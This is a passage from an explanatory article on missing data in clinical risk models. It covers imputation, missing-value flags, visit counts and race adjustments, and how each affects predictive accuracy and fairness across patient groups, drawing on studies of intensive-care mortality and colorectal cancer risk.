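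The researchers also predicted deaths over the following week for 36,296 intensive-care patients, using 67 laboratory tests from the first day. Filling in missing values with the overall mean gave an AUC of 0.745, and using the mean for Black or non-Black patients gave 0.744. They then supposed that the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. With the overall mean, the model missed 27% of the Black patients who died and 37% of the others who died. With group means, it missed 46% of the Black patients who died and 35% of the others. The standard errors imply that only about 36 Black patients in the test set died, so the change from 27% to 46% amounts to about seven people. The result for privately insured patients is firmer, since group means raised the share of deaths missed from 44% to 60%, or about 23 more patients.

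A possible reason is that a group mean reveals the patient's group. If developers fill in missing values with one number for privately insured patients and another for publicly insured patients, the model can use those numbers as a group variable, even if the developers didn't mean to include one.

Imputation also has to work for one patient at a time in a clinic. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, compared multiple imputation with regression imputation, which fills each blank once with a stored equation. Regression imputation is easier to use because multiple imputation generally needs access to the original training data. A new patient's outcome is also unknown, so a clinic can't follow the standard advice for multiple imputation, which is to include the outcome when estimating missing covariates. In simulations where values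 could be missing in the clinic, models were better calibrated when the researchers omitted the outcome from imputation at every stage. Regression imputation then did about as well as multiple imputation.

### Visit counts and missing-value flags

A missing-value flag is an extra input that is 1 when a value is blank and 0 when it isn't. Flags and visit counts often improve prediction because doctors choose whom to test. In the intensive-care data, adding flags to multiple imputation raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.785. Jeanselme and colleagues point out that flags can widen the gap between groups, and the AUC gap between privately and publicly insured patients grew from 0.040 to 0.052. But the AUC rose in both groups, and the share of deaths missed fell from 42% to 30% among privately insured patients and from 35% to 29% among publicly insured ones. Adding flags therefore seems worthwhile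 for both groups, as long as staff keep ordering tests in the same way.

In Sisk and colleagues' simulations, however, flags usually made little difference. They helped when the chance of a value being missing depended on the outcome and the clinic allowed missing values. When the clinic required complete data, the same flags made predicted risks too low on average. For example, suppose half of the patients in the training data have no blood pressure reading, and the outcome happens to 18% of them and 6% of the others. If the clinic then measures everyone, the flag is always 0. A model with the flag as its only input would predict a 6% risk for every patient, although their average risk is 12%.

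*Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a later simulation based on records of falls in older adults, found no overall benefit from flags for missing values. Its imputation got 45–60% of the missing yes-or-no values wrong, which may have affected the result. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (Teeple, 2023) used data from one site to compare ways of handling missing laboratory data in a model that predicts death to guide palliative care. No method removed the existing racial disparities, and flags produced the largest ones, which would have directed more palliative care to White patients.

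Unequal access can produce such a disparity even when flags improve average accuracy. Take 1,000 invented patients, half of whom have had a cholesterol test:

| Patients | Number | True risk | Prediction without a flag | Prediction with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 500 | 10% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Not tested because they seemed healthy | 450 | 4% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Not tested because they couldn't afford it | 50 | 12% | 7.4% | 4.8% |

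The flag improves predictions for 950 people but worsens them for the 50 with the highest risk. A more useful flag would indicate why a test result is missing. Many EHRs store orders as well as results, so developers can separate tests that nobody ordered from tests that a doctor ordered but the patient never had. If the hospital asks patients whether they have trouble affording care, developers can also add their answers as an input.

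Testing habits also differ between hospitals. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* explains that what a site records depends on its staff, instruments, usual practice and financial incentives. Visit counts also depend on the site, and two hospitals may extract them differently, as happened when the readmission model was moved to a safety-net hospital.

Developers can test whether such inputs are safe to use:

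1. Train the model with clinical inputs only, then with flags, with visit counts and with both.
2. Compare sensitivity and calibration among patients with no visits or one visit in the past two years, with two to five, and with six or more. Repeat the comparison by access group.
3. Test every version at another site and on records from a later year, without retraining.
4. Set all the flags to 0, with estimates in place of the missing values, and see how far the predicted risks move. This shows what could happen if the clinic began to test everyone.

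This test should use outcomes that are recorded regardless of how often people visit, such as deaths from a national register, where they suit the purpose. Developers should leave out an input or replace it with a measurement if it improves predictions for frequent visitors but lowers sensitivity for people with few visits, or if it improves predictions only at the original site.

### Race and the reliability of family history

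A model can also account for uneven recording if its inputs include each patient's group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this with family history of colorectal cancer. People may not know what illnesses their relatives had, and doctors may not ask. Earlier studies found that family history of cancer was better known and better documented among White patients, so a record of no family history may be less reliable for a Black patient.

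The data covered 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, recruited mainly from community health centres. Of Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of colorectal cancer and 7.2% didn't know, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. Black participants nevertheless had slightly more colorectal cancer over the next ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

One model predicted ten-year risk from age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. A second model added race and allowed the effect of family history to differ by race.

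| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for family history, White participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Odds ratio for family history, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Odds ratio for Black participants with no reported family history, compared with White ones | Not in the model | 1.38 |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half at highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

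The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White ones. Adding race improved calibration in both groups but hardly changed the AUC. If doctors offered screening to the half at highest predicted risk, more of the people screened would be Black under the model with race than under the one without it.

Zink and colleagues conclude that underreporting of family history contributes to these results, but it probably explains only a small part of them. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants truly had a family history, the same share as White participants who reported one. Then about 2.7% of the Black participants who reported none would have one. That would lower an odds ratio of 1.74, the figure for White participants in a simpler model, only to about 1.71. Missing reports alone can't push the odds ratio below 1, yet the same model gave 0.98 for Black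 participants. False reports, such as naming the wrong type of cancer in a relative, would weaken the association much more.

Chance may also play a part, since only about 50 of the Black participants who reported a family history developed the cancer. By contrast, *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer* reports that in the US Women's Health Initiative, African American women with a family history appeared to be at greater risk than White women, although only 98 African American women in the study had the disease.

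Most of the change in who is selected must come from the odds ratio of 1.38, because it applies to the 94% of Black participants who reported no family history. Zink and colleagues attribute that odds ratio to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care. The difference in the value of family history persisted after they adjusted for education, income and insurance. The study is therefore good evidence that a model that omits race can underestimate risk for Black patients, but weaker evidence that unreliable family histories are the main reason.

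### When a group variable helps and when it builds in bias

These results seem to conflict with Yan's simulations, but the faulty data were different. In the simulations, adding a group variable made errors less equal when group membership affected only whether the dataset captured the outcome. If outcomes are missing more often in one group, the variable adjusts for whose outcomes get recorded. In the cancer study, the covariate was less reliable in one group, while the outcomes came from cancer registries and death records as well as follow-up surveys, so the group variable could adjust for what a missing family history meant.

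The table shows both effects in the hypertension example. It covers people without a record of hypertension, and each error is the predicted rate minus the true rate, in percentage points. Where covariates are faulty, 80% of hypertension cases are recorded in group A and 40% in group B; otherwise, 80% are recorded in both. Where outcomes are faulty, the dataset includes 90% of outcomes in group A and 60% in group B.

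| Faulty data | True rates, A and B | Errors without the group variable, A and B | Errors with it, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates | 6.8%, 9.3% | +1.4, −1.1 | 0, 0 |
| Outcomes | 6.8%, 6.8% | −1.7, −1.7 | −0.7, −2.7 |
| Both | 6.8%, 9.3% | −1.0, −3.5 | −0.7, −3.7 |

When both the covariates and the recorded outcomes are faulty, the model with the group variable predicts a lower risk for group B than for group A, although group B's true risk is higher. Unequal access can easily affect both, so developers should check the outcomes before they add a group variable, whether it records race, insurance or distance to care.

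### Objections to using race

Race adjustments have done harm before. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula for kidney function that raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. The cancer model estimated the effect of race from later outcomes rather than relying on a biological guess, but this supports its use of race only if the outcome data are sound.

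*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes two more concerns. Using race may amount to profiling, because it judges a person by a group average, and it may encourage people to treat a social category as a biological one. The paper also describes the opposite concern, that leaving race out could make predictions less accurate for everyone and particularly disadvantage minority patients.

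*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that data on race and ethnicity are often unreliable, which can distort measures of algorithmic bias. A race adjustment also can't help patients whose race isn't recorded.

Many medical specialties and institutions have been abandoning race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In an Undark opinion article, *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor welcomes PREVENT, race-neutral equations for assessing heart disease risk. The older equation used race and drew on data from people who enrolled in studies between 1968 and 1990.

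Including race as an input may matter less than the debate suggests. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) reports that Madison Coots and colleagues, studying heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, found a smaller clinical benefit from including race than expected, partly because most people would get the same decision either way. A small average benefit can still matter to people near a decision threshold, and the study compared predictions in general, not models built on unevenly recorded data.

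Where possible, it is better to measure what race stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a method for this and applies it to lung function. The method involves searching for individual traits that explain the differences between groups, building models without the demographic variable, and comparing them with the adjusted equations on familiar and new datasets. For family history, a developer could record whether anyone asked the patient about it and how much the patient knows about each relative. If a group difference remains after these measurements are included, and the outcomes are equally complete across groups, including race may still be justified.

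### Choosing a remedy

| Mechanism found | Remedy | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured patients have diagnoses from other providers | Link claims | The clinic will have the claims when it uses the model | Share of patients matched, and diagnoses gained, in each group |
| Uninsured patients have diagnoses from other providers | Link those providers' records, or ask patients | Records match correctly, and patients know their diagnoses | Match and response rates by group |
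| Nobody has diagnosed the disease | Measure everyone at the point of use | Staff measure in the same way for every patient, and as in the training data | Repeat readings in a sample from each group |
| Values are blank, and other recorded data explain why | Imputation | Gaps don't depend on the missing values themselves | Sensitivity by group under several imputation methods |
| Doctors test the patients they think are ill | Missing-value flags | Testing habits stay the same | Results with and without flags, at another site and in a later year |
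| Patients can't get the tests they need | Flags that give the reason, with an input for access | The hospital records the reason correctly | Test a random sample of untested patients |
| A covariate is less reliable in one group | Record how reliable it is; failing that, add a group variable | Outcomes are equally complete in each group | Calibration by group against a registry |
| Outcomes are less complete in one group | Correct the outcomes before considering a group variable | The external data capture every outcome | Observability by group |
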